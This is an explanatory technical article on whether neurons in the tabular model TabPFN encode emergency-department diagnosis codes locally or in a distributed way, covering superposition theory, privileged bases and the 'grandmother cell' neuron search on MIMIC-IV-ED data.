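# How neurons in clinical tabular models encode medical concepts: localised or distributed

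## The question, the models and the diagnosis codes

TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables. When researchers ran it on emergency department records and compared its neurons' activations with the patients' diagnoses, only a few neurons had a particular link to any diagnosis code. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reported this for a version with 2,304 neurons, where even the most selective neurons favoured one group of diagnoses only moderately. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied a different measure to a newer version and found that fewer than 1% of its neurons had a statistically significant link to a specific code.

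The rare neurons are easy to misread. They might be where TabPFN represents a diagnosis, or they might be the most visible parts of a pattern spread across many neurons. They might also respond to something else, such as heart rate, and match a diagnosis only because patients with that diagnosis tend to have a fast pulse.

### The table

Both studies used MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records from 2011 to 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each row of the table is one visit. The 64 columns hold what is known at triage, when staff sort arriving patients by urgency: vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, the main complaint, a pain score, the number of recent hospital stays, and existing conditions such as dementia or hypothyroidism. One further column, the target, holds the outcome to predict. The studies had four targets: death in hospital,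 transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these two, and admission to hospital.

A neural network turns such a row into a prediction through a series of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and outputs new ones. In the TabPFN studies, a neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for one patient record.

### One patient's row inside TabPFN

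TabPFN makes predictions by in-context learning. The user gives it past visits with known outcomes together with the new visits, and it returns predictions for the new ones in a single pass. Its weights, the stored numbers that govern the computation, stay fixed, whereas most classifiers learn from a hospital's data by adjusting theirs. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which Knauer and Rodner searched.

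TabPFN first rescales each column by its mean and spread in the labelled rows. If the patients in those rows have an average heart rate of 88 with a standard deviation of 15, a new patient's heart rate of 118 becomes 2. A learned linear map then turns the rescaled values into vectors of 192 numbers. By default, version 2 combines two columns in each vector. Version 2.5 combines three, according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the technical report from Prior Labs, the company that develops the model. The software may also add or drop columns before it starts, according to *TabPFN-Wide* (2025). As a result, a vector often doesn't correspond to a single entry in the patient's chart.

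The target cell gets its own vector. For past patients, this vector starts from the known outcome. The new patient has no outcome yet, so TabPFN uses a placeholder, which *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) describes as a dummy label, such as the average of the known outcomes.

Every layer then performs three operations on these vectors:

1. Attention across columns. Each vector collects a weighted mixture of information from the other vectors in the same row. Through this step the heart rate can reach the target vector.
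2. Attention across rows. Each vector collects information from the same column in the labelled visits. Here the new patient's target vector can draw on the outcomes of similar past patients. New patients never draw on one another.
3. A small feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately.

No operation overwrites the vector. If $h$ is the patient's target vector and $f$ is one of the three operations, the step is

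$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h + f(h)),$$

where LayerNorm brings the 192 numbers back to a standard scale. The target vector therefore runs through the whole network and gathers contributions on the way. After the last layer TabPFN converts this one vector into a probability for each outcome. Version 2 has 12 layers and the version 2.5 classifier has 24. The version 2.5 model for numerical targets has 18, with the same vector width of 192, as *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports. *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describe later releases, which neither neuron search covered.

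The "neurons" in both searches are coordinates of the running target vector. In much other work on neural networks, a neuron is a unit inside the feed-forward part, which applies its own threshold-like function to its input. A coordinate of the running vector has no such function, and later operations use it through weighted sums of all 192 coordinates. The 2,304 neurons are these 192 coordinates, each read at 12 depths. Because each layer adds to the existing vector, neuron 50 in layer 8 and neuron 50 in layer 9 are two readings of the same coordinate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) compared six tabular models and found that the vectors in neighbouring layers are generally very similar.

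The searches also leave out the vectors of the other columns, so they would miss a diagnosis that TabPFN encodes only there. This gap may be small, because the target vector evidently carries a good deal besides the forecast. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave version 2 simple arithmetic tables and could read the input values from the target vector alone by about layer 5.

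Hollmann and colleagues pretrained each of their models on about 130 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and applies small neural networks, decision trees and other functions along the arrows. It then takes the values at some points of the graph as columns and at another point as the target. TabPFN learned by predicting hidden target values. The tables have up to 160 columns, none of which represents anything real, such as shock or heart failure.

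Balef and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "France", which a language model can connect because its training text links them many times. TabPFN has no such text to draw on. Any information it has about shock in version 2 must come from the table it is given, which does not include the diagnosis codes. The closest substitutes are the columns for existing conditions.

The statement needs a qualification for version 2.5. According to Prior Labs, its default classifier weights were trained further on real data. The company's technical report lists the 43 tables used, one of which is titled "Cardio Disease". Weights trained only on synthetic data are also available. Knauer and colleagues give their software version, 6.3.2, but not which weights they used, so the model they searched may well have been trained on some medical tables. This probably changes little, because TabPFN receives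 every column as numbers, and a table on heart disease could teach it the typical shape of medical data but hardly what heart failure is.

### ICD codes as concept labels

To test whether a neuron's activity tracks a medical concept, a researcher needs to know which patients the concept applies to. Both studies identified them using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system of diagnosis labels that the World Health Organization maintains. Hospitals assign these codes after a visit, for the patient's record and billing.

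The codes form a hierarchy, and the studies used three of its levels. The letter R covers signs and symptoms. R57 is shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. R570 is cardiogenic shock, which is caused by a heart that pumps too little blood. Knauer and Rodner had 24 concepts at the letter level, 1,239 at the middle level and 5,684 at the lowest. Each concept is a column of ones and zeros, with one entry per visit. A visit with the code R570 has a one at all three levels, so a neuron that followed cardiogenic shock perfectly would also show some association with R57 and R.

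Single-letter categories occur often but can group very different conditions. E, for example, includes both obesity (E66) and disturbances of the body's salts and fluids (E87), which have little in common clinically. The lowest-level codes are precise, but many occur in only one or a few visits. Knauer and colleagues dropped every code with fewer than 100 occurrences, which left 354 concepts at the lowest level and 282 at the middle one.

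Diagnosis codes are useful as labels because they cover thousands of conditions, people with no stake in the experiment assigned them, and they need no further annotation. But they record what a hospital documented and billed for, so a zero can mean either that the patient did not have the disease or that nobody recorded it. The codes also rest on tests and observations made after triage. A fast pulse and low oxygen on arrival fit shock, pneumonia and many other conditions, and a network cannot tell these apart if its input columns lack the information needed to do so.

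### Four accounts of where a diagnosis might be

Imagine a layer with four neurons, and patients who may have shock, heart failure or depression. Here are two ways in which the four activations could carry the three diagnoses:

| Patient has only | Localised code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Heart failure | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Depression | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

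In a localised code, one neuron, or very few, encodes a concept and little else. For example, if the first neuron encodes shock, we can read shock from that neuron alone, and the fourth is free for other uses.

In a distributed code, a pattern of values across many neurons represents each concept. The first neuron in the right-hand column has the value 1 for all three diagnoses, so its value alone does not distinguish them. No single neuron is of much use, but a weighted sum of all four identifies every diagnosis without error. If a patient with two diagnoses gets the sum of their patterns, shock with depression gives (2, 0, 2, 0). The test for shock multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in the shock pattern, adds the products and divides by four, which gives 1. The same calculation gives 0 with the heart failure pattern and 1 with the depression pattern.

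Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A layer of four neurons can store three diagnoses without it. If the layer also stores old age, as the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), it is full, because four neurons can hold only four patterns that don't affect each other's readings. A fifth feature has to overlap with some of them, which causes interference. For example, if low oxygen has the pattern (2, 0, 0, 0), a patient with only low oxygen scores 0.5 on the tests for shock, heart failure, depression and old age. TabPFN's target vector has 192 coordinates, and there are almost 30 times as many lowest-level ICD codes. The model would have to use superposition to store each code as a separate feature, but it doesn't have to store them all.

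A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Every neuron in the table's distributed code is polysemantic, but that code involves no superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons does not establish that a network has more concepts to encode than neurons. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Knauer and Rodner, for example, use "superposition" for neurons that encode several concepts, which is polysemanticity as defined here.

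The remaining explanation is that the layer does not encode the diagnosis at all. The first neuron might hold only the patient's heart rate. Most patients in shock have a fast pulse, so the neuron's activation would still be statistically associated with R57. The forecast can produce the same effect. Patients in shock often go to intensive care, so a neuron that carries TabPFN's estimate of that outcome will be more active for them, whether or not anything in the network distinguishes shock from other emergencies. The target vector is there to carry that estimate, so this explanation is a serious possibility for the neurons that the two studies examined.

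### What an auditor could do with the answer

The company's report on version 2.5 lists 51 published uses of TabPFN in healthcare and the life sciences, including predicting acute kidney injury and outcomes after stroke. Some tools have been tested in hospitals. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a program built on TabPFN that predicts how well patients with acute respiratory failure will do on non-invasive ventilation (breathing support through a mask).

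Someone auditing such a tool may want to know whether it relies on a condition that should be irrelevant, for example whether signs of depression make it rate a patient with chest pain as less urgent. Auditors usually use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input columns. These work well when depression is a column, but they cannot show that a network has combined earlier visits, complaints and age into something like depression. To find that, the auditor has to look at the activations. There is little research to build on so far, and Balef and colleagues note that work on tabular models lags behind work on language and vision, where researchers already study single neurons.

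If the code were localised, the audit would be quick. The auditor would record a few thousand neurons over a set of patients, find the one that follows the diagnosis, hold it constant and check whether the predictions change. With a distributed code this test would mislead, because most of the information would remain in the other neurons and the predictions might hardly change. The auditor would then need a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read the concept from many activations at once, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Knauer and Rodner object that such methods usually require a lot of compute to train additional models. A simple probe on a vector of 192 numbers takes little compute, so their objection applies more to autoencoders.

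If TabPFN does not encode the diagnosis, heavier methods such as probes are not enough to make the audit reliable. A probe can pick up heart rate as easily as a single neuron can, and an auditor who trusts the probe would report that the model uses a diagnosis of shock when it actually uses heart rate.

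## What theory predicts for single neurons

Each of the four accounts implies something about what a search of single neurons should find. Part of this follows from geometry alone, because a layer with 192 dimensions can represent only a limited number of concepts without overlap.

### How many diagnoses fit into 192 dimensions

Suppose a layer stores a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of 192 numbers that the network adds to the target vector when the concept is present. Two directions are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding numbers add up to zero. A readout along one direction is then unaffected by the other, as with the shock and depression patterns in the four-neuron example.

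In $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can be mutually orthogonal. To see why, suppose that one of them, $w_1$, were a weighted sum of the others. Taking the dot product of both sides with $w_1$ would give its squared length on the left and zero on the right, which is impossible. Orthogonal directions are therefore linearly independent, and an $m$-dimensional space has at most $m$ linearly independent directions. Knauer and Rodner cite this limit to explain why concepts often involve several neurons and neurons often respond to several concepts.

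Their own 24 letter-level codes are far below the limit. Each could have an orthogonal direction, or even its own neuron, and 168 dimensions would remain for the forecast and everything else. The 1,239 middle-level codes and the 5,684 lowest-level codes can't all have orthogonal directions, and neither can the 282 and 354 that Knauer and colleagues kept after dropping the rare ones.

TabPFN does not need to store all these codes, and with only 64 columns as input, it probably distinguishes far fewer conditions than the ICD lists. The codes also overlap. A layer that stored R570 and the other codes under R57 would not need a separate direction for R57, because summing those codes gives it.

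The 2,304 neurons of the first search outnumber the middle-level codes, but they are 12 readings of the same vector, so they do not give these codes more room. An operation in layer 9 can use only the target vector as it stands at that point, not the version from layer 3, so a concept that has to last through the network needs space at every depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, makes the same point about the geometric limits, which apply to one place in a network at a time. The 12 layers could together handle more than 192 concepts if different layers held different ones. The limit at each depth would still be the same, however, and the strong similarity of neighbouring layers suggests that few concepts are replaced from one layer to the next.

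The vectors of the other columns give the model more room to store information about each patient. With two columns per vector, 64 columns add 32 vectors of 192 numbers each. Attention can bring information from these into the target vector when needed, so the target vector needs to hold less itself.

The model therefore has enough capacity to represent the broad codes without superposition, so if no neuron followed a letter such as R, a lack of capacity could not explain it.

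### What overlapping directions cost

For the narrow codes, overlap would be unavoidable if the layer stored them all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network loses by it, using networks small enough to inspect completely. The model is

$$h = Wf = \sum_i f_i w_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, for example 1 if a patient has a certain diagnosis and 0 otherwise. Its direction $w_i$ is a column of the matrix $W$, and $h$ is the layer's vector. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

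$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the second is interference from every other feature that is present and overlaps with it. The toy network can suppress some of this interference by adding a constant, which may be negative, and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little error because they interfere only when they occur together.

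Diagnosis codes are rare in this sense, since a visit carries a few codes out of thousands. High-dimensional spaces also have room for a great many directions that are almost orthogonal. Among $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}},$$

a limit known as the Welch bound. For 5,684 codes in 192 dimensions, this is only 0.071. Suppose the directions are spread as evenly as possible and a patient has ten other codes. Their contributions, each around plus or minus 0.071, would typically combine to about $0.071 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.22$, against a signal of 1. That would separate most patients who have a code from most who don't, although for a very rare code the false alarms could still outnumber the true cases.

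Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features on opposite directions have ½ each, and the five in the pentagon have ⅖ each. The capacities in a layer can add up to at most $m$. In the four-neuron example, adding low oxygen as a fifth feature gives it a capacity of $16/(16 + 4 \times 4) = 0.5$ and leaves 0.8 for each of the other four, a total of 3.7 out of a possible 4. If TabPFN's target vector gave all 5,684 codes equal shares, each would get at most 0.034 of a dimension.

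Training divides capacity among features according to how much each one matters for the network's errors. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Sharing occurs only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare extreme values. A yes-or-no feature that is present with probability $p$ has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which exceeds 3 if $p$ is below about 21%, as it is for nearly all diagnosis codes.

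The toy models are trained to preserve the features, or to compute something from each of them. TabPFN was pretrained only to make correct predictions, so its training encouraged a direction for depression only if something like depression helps with prediction. By the logic of the toy models, a diagnosis that makes no difference to the prediction would get no capacity, which is the account in which the layer does not encode the diagnosis at all.

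### Two diagnoses in one neuron

In the smallest case of superposition, one neuron encodes two diagnoses. Shi and colleagues analyse this case with $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $f_1$ is shock and $f_2$ is depression, each present independently with probability $p$, the neuron's value is 1 for shock alone, −1 for depression alone, and 0 for neither. It is also 0 for a patient with both, so no decoder can tell that patient from one with neither.

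A ReLU decoder reads shock as $\max(h, 0)$ and depression as $\max(-h, 0)$. It is wrong only for patients with both, who occur with probability $p^2$. The share of the variance in shock that it recovers is therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best decoder of shock from $h$, with no restriction on its form, has $R^2 = 0.89$ if each diagnosis affects 10% of patients and 0.99 if each affects 1%, approaching 1 as the diagnoses become rarer. A linear decoder can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant. Because $h$ has twice the variance of $f_1$, its squared correlation with shock is 1/2, so the best linear decoder has $R^2 = 1/2$ however rare the diagnoses are.

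A linear probe can therefore get a mediocre score on a layer that encodes the diagnosis almost perfectly. A neuron search can avoid this weakness. Knauer and Rodner scored neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis and does not assume a straight-line relationship. Their measure would link this neuron strongly to both shock and depression, so the neuron would not count as selective for either.

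### Rotation also produces mixed neurons

The distributed code in the four-neuron table has mixed neurons but no overlapping directions, because it is a rotated version of a localised code. In a two-neuron example, suppose that shock has the direction (1, 0) and depression (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both diagnoses, but the directions remain orthogonal, so a readout can still separate the diagnoses perfectly. The capacities are still 1, because $C_i$ depends only on dot products between directions, which rotation does not change.

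*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this point to explain earlier findings from an image classifier, in which one neuron responded to both lipstick and wild boars. The paper treats such mixtures as a consequence of describing the same vectors in different coordinates. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) instead attributes mixed neurons to there being more features than neurons, so that some neurons have to represent several features. Both explanations are correct for the situations they describe, and the neurons look alike in either case.

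Neurons can also become mixed by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that two features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. This happens when the random starting weights favour the same neuron for both features and training then strengthens the overlap, for example because a penalty on activity pushes each feature onto a single neuron. If 24 features each settled on one of 192 neurons at random, each of the 276 pairs of features would have a 1 in 192 chance of sharing a neuron, so we would expect about 1.4 shared pairs. An effect this small could produce an occasional mixed neuron in TabPFN but could not make most neurons mixed.

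### Whether the running vector has preferred axes

Rotation makes a difference only if the axes already mean something. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged if something in the network makes the individual coordinates special. The units inside a feed-forward network have privileged axes because a threshold-like function is applied to each unit separately, but in theory a transformer's running vector does not. Every operation reads the vector through one learned matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the vector, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes, and by their usage the two TabPFN searches did not examine neurons.

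In a standard transformer, only LayerNorm could break this symmetry, because it often multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Balef and colleagues list zero learned parameters for LayerNorm in TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5, so it has no such factors there. It still subtracts the mean, which removes one dimension (the 192 numbers always add up to zero) but treats all coordinates alike. TabPFN's architecture therefore gives no coordinate a special role.

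Trained language models nevertheless have preferred axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. They also computed the kurtosis of the numbers within each vector. If features pointed in random directions, these numbers would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors.

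They then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats every rotation alike did not remove the pattern. Limited numerical precision did not explain it either, because rotating the finished model barely changed its performance. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well and had no preferred axes in the running vector. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual method for training transformers. It scales the updates to each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

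Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same language model of 12 million parameters once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which behaves identically in rotated coordinates. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With gradient descent it stayed at the normal value, although training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that rotates the updates before scaling them, which also removed nearly all the extreme coordinates. *S2D* (2026) concludes from such results that the extreme values are mostly unneeded by-products of training.

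A similar effect is likely in TabPFN if its developers trained it with Adam, but these experiments were all on language models. They also concern the size of the activations more than their meaning. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten does not change their mutual information with a concept, so an unusually large coordinate is not necessarily a better detector of that concept. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features align with the large coordinates, which would make localised codes somewhat more likely than one would expect from the architecture.

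TabPFN, however, was pretrained on artificial tables, so it had no opportunity to assign a coordinate to shock. It also adds a partly random vector to each column's entries to tell columns apart, as Hollmann and colleagues describe. How information about heart rate spreads over the 192 coordinates may therefore depend partly on a random draw. A neuron could still specialise in something general, such as how unusual a row is, and correlate with a diagnosis for that reason.

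To test whether the axes matter for a given diagnosis, a researcher can multiply all recorded vectors by the same random rotation matrix, repeat the neuron search on the rotated coordinates, and do this for many rotations. If the best original neuron is far better than the best rotated coordinates, the network's own axes matter for that diagnosis.

### A signal spread over 192 neurons

Suppose that the 192 neurons vary independently across patients and by equal amounts, and that the layer encodes the severity of shock as an evenly weighted sum,

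$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{192}}{\sqrt{192}}.$$

A probe that adds up all the neurons recovers $s$ exactly. Each neuron on its own has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{192} \approx 0.072$ with it. If all quantities are normally distributed, the mutual information between two variables with correlation $\rho$ is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \rho^2),$$

which gives about 0.0026 nats (the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). For comparison, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats. A search through single neurons would find almost nothing in a layer from which the signal can be read perfectly. With 10,000 patients, correlations due to chance alone are around 0.01, so most or all of the neurons would have a statistically significant link to $s$, and none would stand out from the rest.

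Perfectly even weights are a special case, however, and a random direction gives some neurons larger weights than others. To generate a random direction, one can draw 192 numbers from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. Each neuron's correlation with $s$ then equals its weight. The median absolute correlation is about 0.05 and the largest is about 0.21. These correspond to mutual information of 0.0012 and 0.022 nats, so the best neuron scores almost 20 times as high as a typical one. This neuron has no special relation to shock, and rotating the axes would put a different one in its place.

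A fully distributed code therefore still produces a few neurons that stand out. In outline, this is also what both TabPFN searches found.

Searching over many diagnoses further raises the best correlation expected by chance. With independent random directions for 24 codes, one layer has 4,608 neuron-code pairs, and the best has a correlation of about 0.27. With 5,684 codes, it has more than a million pairs, and the best reaches about 0.35. Searching more layers also raises the best correlation, but by less. For one diagnosis, 2,304 independent neurons would raise it from 0.21 to about 0.26, but TabPFN's layers are too similar to add that much.

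These figures are probably too low because they assume that neurons are independent. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many separate patterns of variation account for 90% of the variance in each layer of TabPFN-3. The number rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell sharply near the output. If a layer has only 20 equally strong patterns, mixed at random over 192 neurons, a signal that follows one of them has a typical correlation of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ with a neuron, and the best neuron reaches about 0.6. That neuron could easily be mistaken for a dedicated one, even though the code is just as distributed as before. A fixed threshold such as 0.2 is therefore of little use for real activations. The rotation test provides a better threshold because the rotated vectors keep the layer's actual patterns of variation.

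Real diagnoses are also binary and mostly rare, which lowers the values further. If the 1% of patients with the highest $s$ receive the code, the best neuron's correlation with the code is about 0.06 instead of 0.21. No neuron can have more than 0.056 nats of mutual information with such a code, because that is the code's entropy. Low mutual information with a rare code is therefore weak evidence about whether the layer encodes it.

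### What to look for

A localised code is the easiest of the four to recognise. One neuron should predict the concept nearly as well as a linear probe on the whole layer, but no single neuron should do so after the axes are rotated. The probe's accuracy should not change, because its weights can be rotated along with the axes.

Distributed codes and superposition are harder to tell apart. In both, single neurons usually carry only a weak signal for a concept, and the concept can usually still be read after the activation space is rotated. The neuron that held both shock and depression is an exception, because it is a case of superposition that depends on the neuron's axis. The main difference is interference between concepts in superposition, which should show up as errors for patients who have several conditions at once.

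The best neuron can correlate with a diagnosis even if the layer does not encode it. If heart rate has a correlation of 0.3 with shock, a neuron that encodes only heart rate has the same correlation. This is higher than the 0.21 of the best neuron in the independent example, where the layer did encode shock. To detect this, a researcher has to compare patients with the same heart rate, and likewise patients with the same forecast, and check whether the activations still separate those with the diagnosis from those without it.

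More than one account can also be true at once. For example, a single neuron may represent one broad code while hundreds of narrow codes are in superposition. The table gives the typical result for each account on its own.

| Account | Best single neuron | Probe on the whole layer | After rotating the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised code | Nearly as good as the probe, with weak links to unrelated codes | Accurate, with most of the weight on one or a few neurons | Best neuron becomes much weaker; linear probe unchanged |
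| Distributed code without superposition | Weak, but well above the typical neuron | Accurate, with the weight spread over many neurons | Little change |
| Superposition | Usually weak, and linked to several codes | Linear probe loses accuracy through interference; a nonlinear one may do better | Little change, unless the shared directions lie along the axes |
| No code for the diagnosis | As strong as the link between the diagnosis and what the neuron really holds, such as heart rate | No better than a prediction from heart rate, the forecast or whatever else the layer holds | Weaker if one neuron holds the substitute; otherwise little change |

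## The first search for neurons tuned to diagnosis codes

Knauer and Rodner looked for neurons with a strong link to one diagnosis code and weak links to all others. The extreme case is a "grandmother cell", a term from neuroscience for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They compared every neuron with every code, which requires no probe or autoencoder. However, their scores rank the neurons against one another, and ranking alone ensures that only a few stand out for any code.

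### The visits and the predictions

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prepared the patient table in *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* so that researchers could compare models on the same data. They kept the 441,437 visits by adults with a recorded triage level, filled in missing vital signs with the median, and set aside a random fifth for testing. About 47% of the visits ended in admission to hospital. A "critical outcome" is either death in hospital (0.9% of visits) or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (5.6%).

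TabPFN can't take in hundreds of thousands of labelled rows, so Knauer and Rodner gave it samples of 512 visits for predicting death, 2,712 for intensive care, 2,948 for the critical outcome and 10,000 for admission. They left out many patients without the rarer outcomes to make the classes more equal. If half of the 512 patients died, the sample contains only 256 of the 3,295 deaths in the benchmark's training data. A sample with all of those deaths and equal classes would have needed only 6,590 rows. Knauer and Rodner don't explain why the samples for death, intensive care and the critical outcome are so much smaller than the one for admission.

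They used TabPFN 2.0.9 without tuning and measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. TabPFN reached between 0.79 and 0.88 on the four tasks, predicting about as well as models that had far more data. The best model that Xie and colleagues trained on all 353,150 training visits reached 0.88 for the critical outcome and 0.82 for admission, while the triage nurse's urgency level alone reached 0.80 and 0.71.

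Its scores may be slightly too high because some patients visited the emergency department several times and appear in both the training and test data. The two sets contain 182,588 and 65,169 patients, but the whole collection has only 216,877, so at least 30,880 are in both. Knauer and colleagues removed these patients from the training data in their later search.

The diagnosis codes come from a separate part of the records. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-ED*, explain that trained coders assign up to nine codes to each emergency visit. Most visits have far fewer, as MIMIC's *The diagnosis table* lists 899,050 entries for roughly 425,000 visits, or about two per visit. When the codes are reduced to single letters, a typical patient therefore has a one for one or two of the 24 codes and a zero for the rest.

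### Scoring a neuron for a code

The search starts from mutual information. If $A$ is a neuron's activation and $B$ is 1 for patients with the code and 0 for the others, their mutual information is

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A), \qquad H(B) = -\sum_b p(b)\ln p(b).$$

$H(B)$ is the uncertainty about the code before we look at the neuron, and $H(B \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are in shock, and a neuron has a high activation for 200 patients, 60 of whom are in shock. The uncertainty is 0.325 nats at first. It rises to 0.611 for patients with a high activation, 30% of whom are in shock, and falls to 0.199 for the others, 5% of whom are in shock. The weighted average is 0.281, so the mutual information is 0.044 nats.

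Real activations can take any value, so a researcher has to estimate these probabilities, for example by sorting the activations into bins. Knauer and Rodner don't say which method they used or how many visits they included, both of which affect how noisy the estimates are for rare codes.

They then replaced the mutual information by a rank. For neuron $i$ and code $j$, they calculated the share of all $N = 2{,}304$ neurons that do at least as well on the code:

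$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{\#\{n : I_{nj} \ge I_{ij}\}}{N}.$$

Their measure of saliency is the surprisal,

$$s_{ij} = -\ln \hat p_{ij}.$$

The neuron with the highest mutual information for a code scores $\ln 2304 = 7.74$. The 23rd best scores 4.6, one in the middle of the ranking scores 0.69, and the last scores 0.

Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that falls on one code:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_{ic}},$$

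where $C$ is the number of codes. A neuron with a surprisal of 6 for shock and 1 each for heart failure and depression has a selectivity of 0.75 for shock.

The result depends heavily on $C$, as Knauer and Rodner point out. A neuron that ranks first for one code and has a surprisal of 1 for each of the others has a selectivity of 0.25 if there are 24 codes, 0.006 if there are 1,239, and 0.001 if there are 5,684. The most selective neurons will therefore almost always belong to single letters, even if the network represents a narrow diagnosis such as cardiogenic shock just as well. The paper's plots also leave out values below 0.01, which probably hides most of the narrow codes. So the finding that some neurons are selective for *high-level* concepts is partly due to there being only 24 of them.

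### The best neuron for each prediction

No single pair of neuron and code has to be best on both measures. Knauer and Rodner first found the Pareto front, which consists of the pairs that no other pair beats on one measure without losing on the other. To choose one pair from it, they rescaled surprisal and selectivity to run from 0 to 1 and took the pair with the highest sum, the knee point. They did this separately for each prediction task:

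| Prediction | Neuron | Layer | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113 | 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | 49 | 8 | V, transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78 | 9 | V, transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 62 | 1 | V, transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

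Two of the four pairs are statistically significant. The highest selectivity in the search was 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner report finding no grandmother cells. The four pairs lie in early, middle and late layers, so Knauer and Rodner suggest that TabPFN may not concentrate such concepts in any one layer.

To interpret a neuron, they took the patients with its code and found the three input columns that had the most mutual information with its activation. For neuron 49, these were hospital stays in the past three months, oxygen saturation and the urgency level. They suggest that the neuron may combine low oxygen and high urgency as signs of a chest injury from a traffic accident, which usually requires admission. For neuron 113, the columns were intensive care stays in the past year, heart rate and hypothyroidism, which have no obvious common link to congenital malformations.

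This method can't show what makes the neuron respond to the code, because it only looks at patients with that code. If neuron 49 followed oxygen saturation in every patient, oxygen saturation would be near the top of the list for accident victims too. To learn what links the neuron to accidents, one would have to compare accident victims with other patients. The list also always has three entries, however weakly they are linked to the neuron.

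### Comparison with single-neuron probes

Knauer and Rodner compared their search with two methods that choose one neuron per code. The first fits a logistic regression on all neurons together and picks the neuron with the largest average SHAP value. In a linear model, a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the distance of its activation from the mean. The second fits a separate logistic regression for each neuron and picks the one that predicts the code best. Their search found pairs with better combinations of surprisal and selectivity than either method did.

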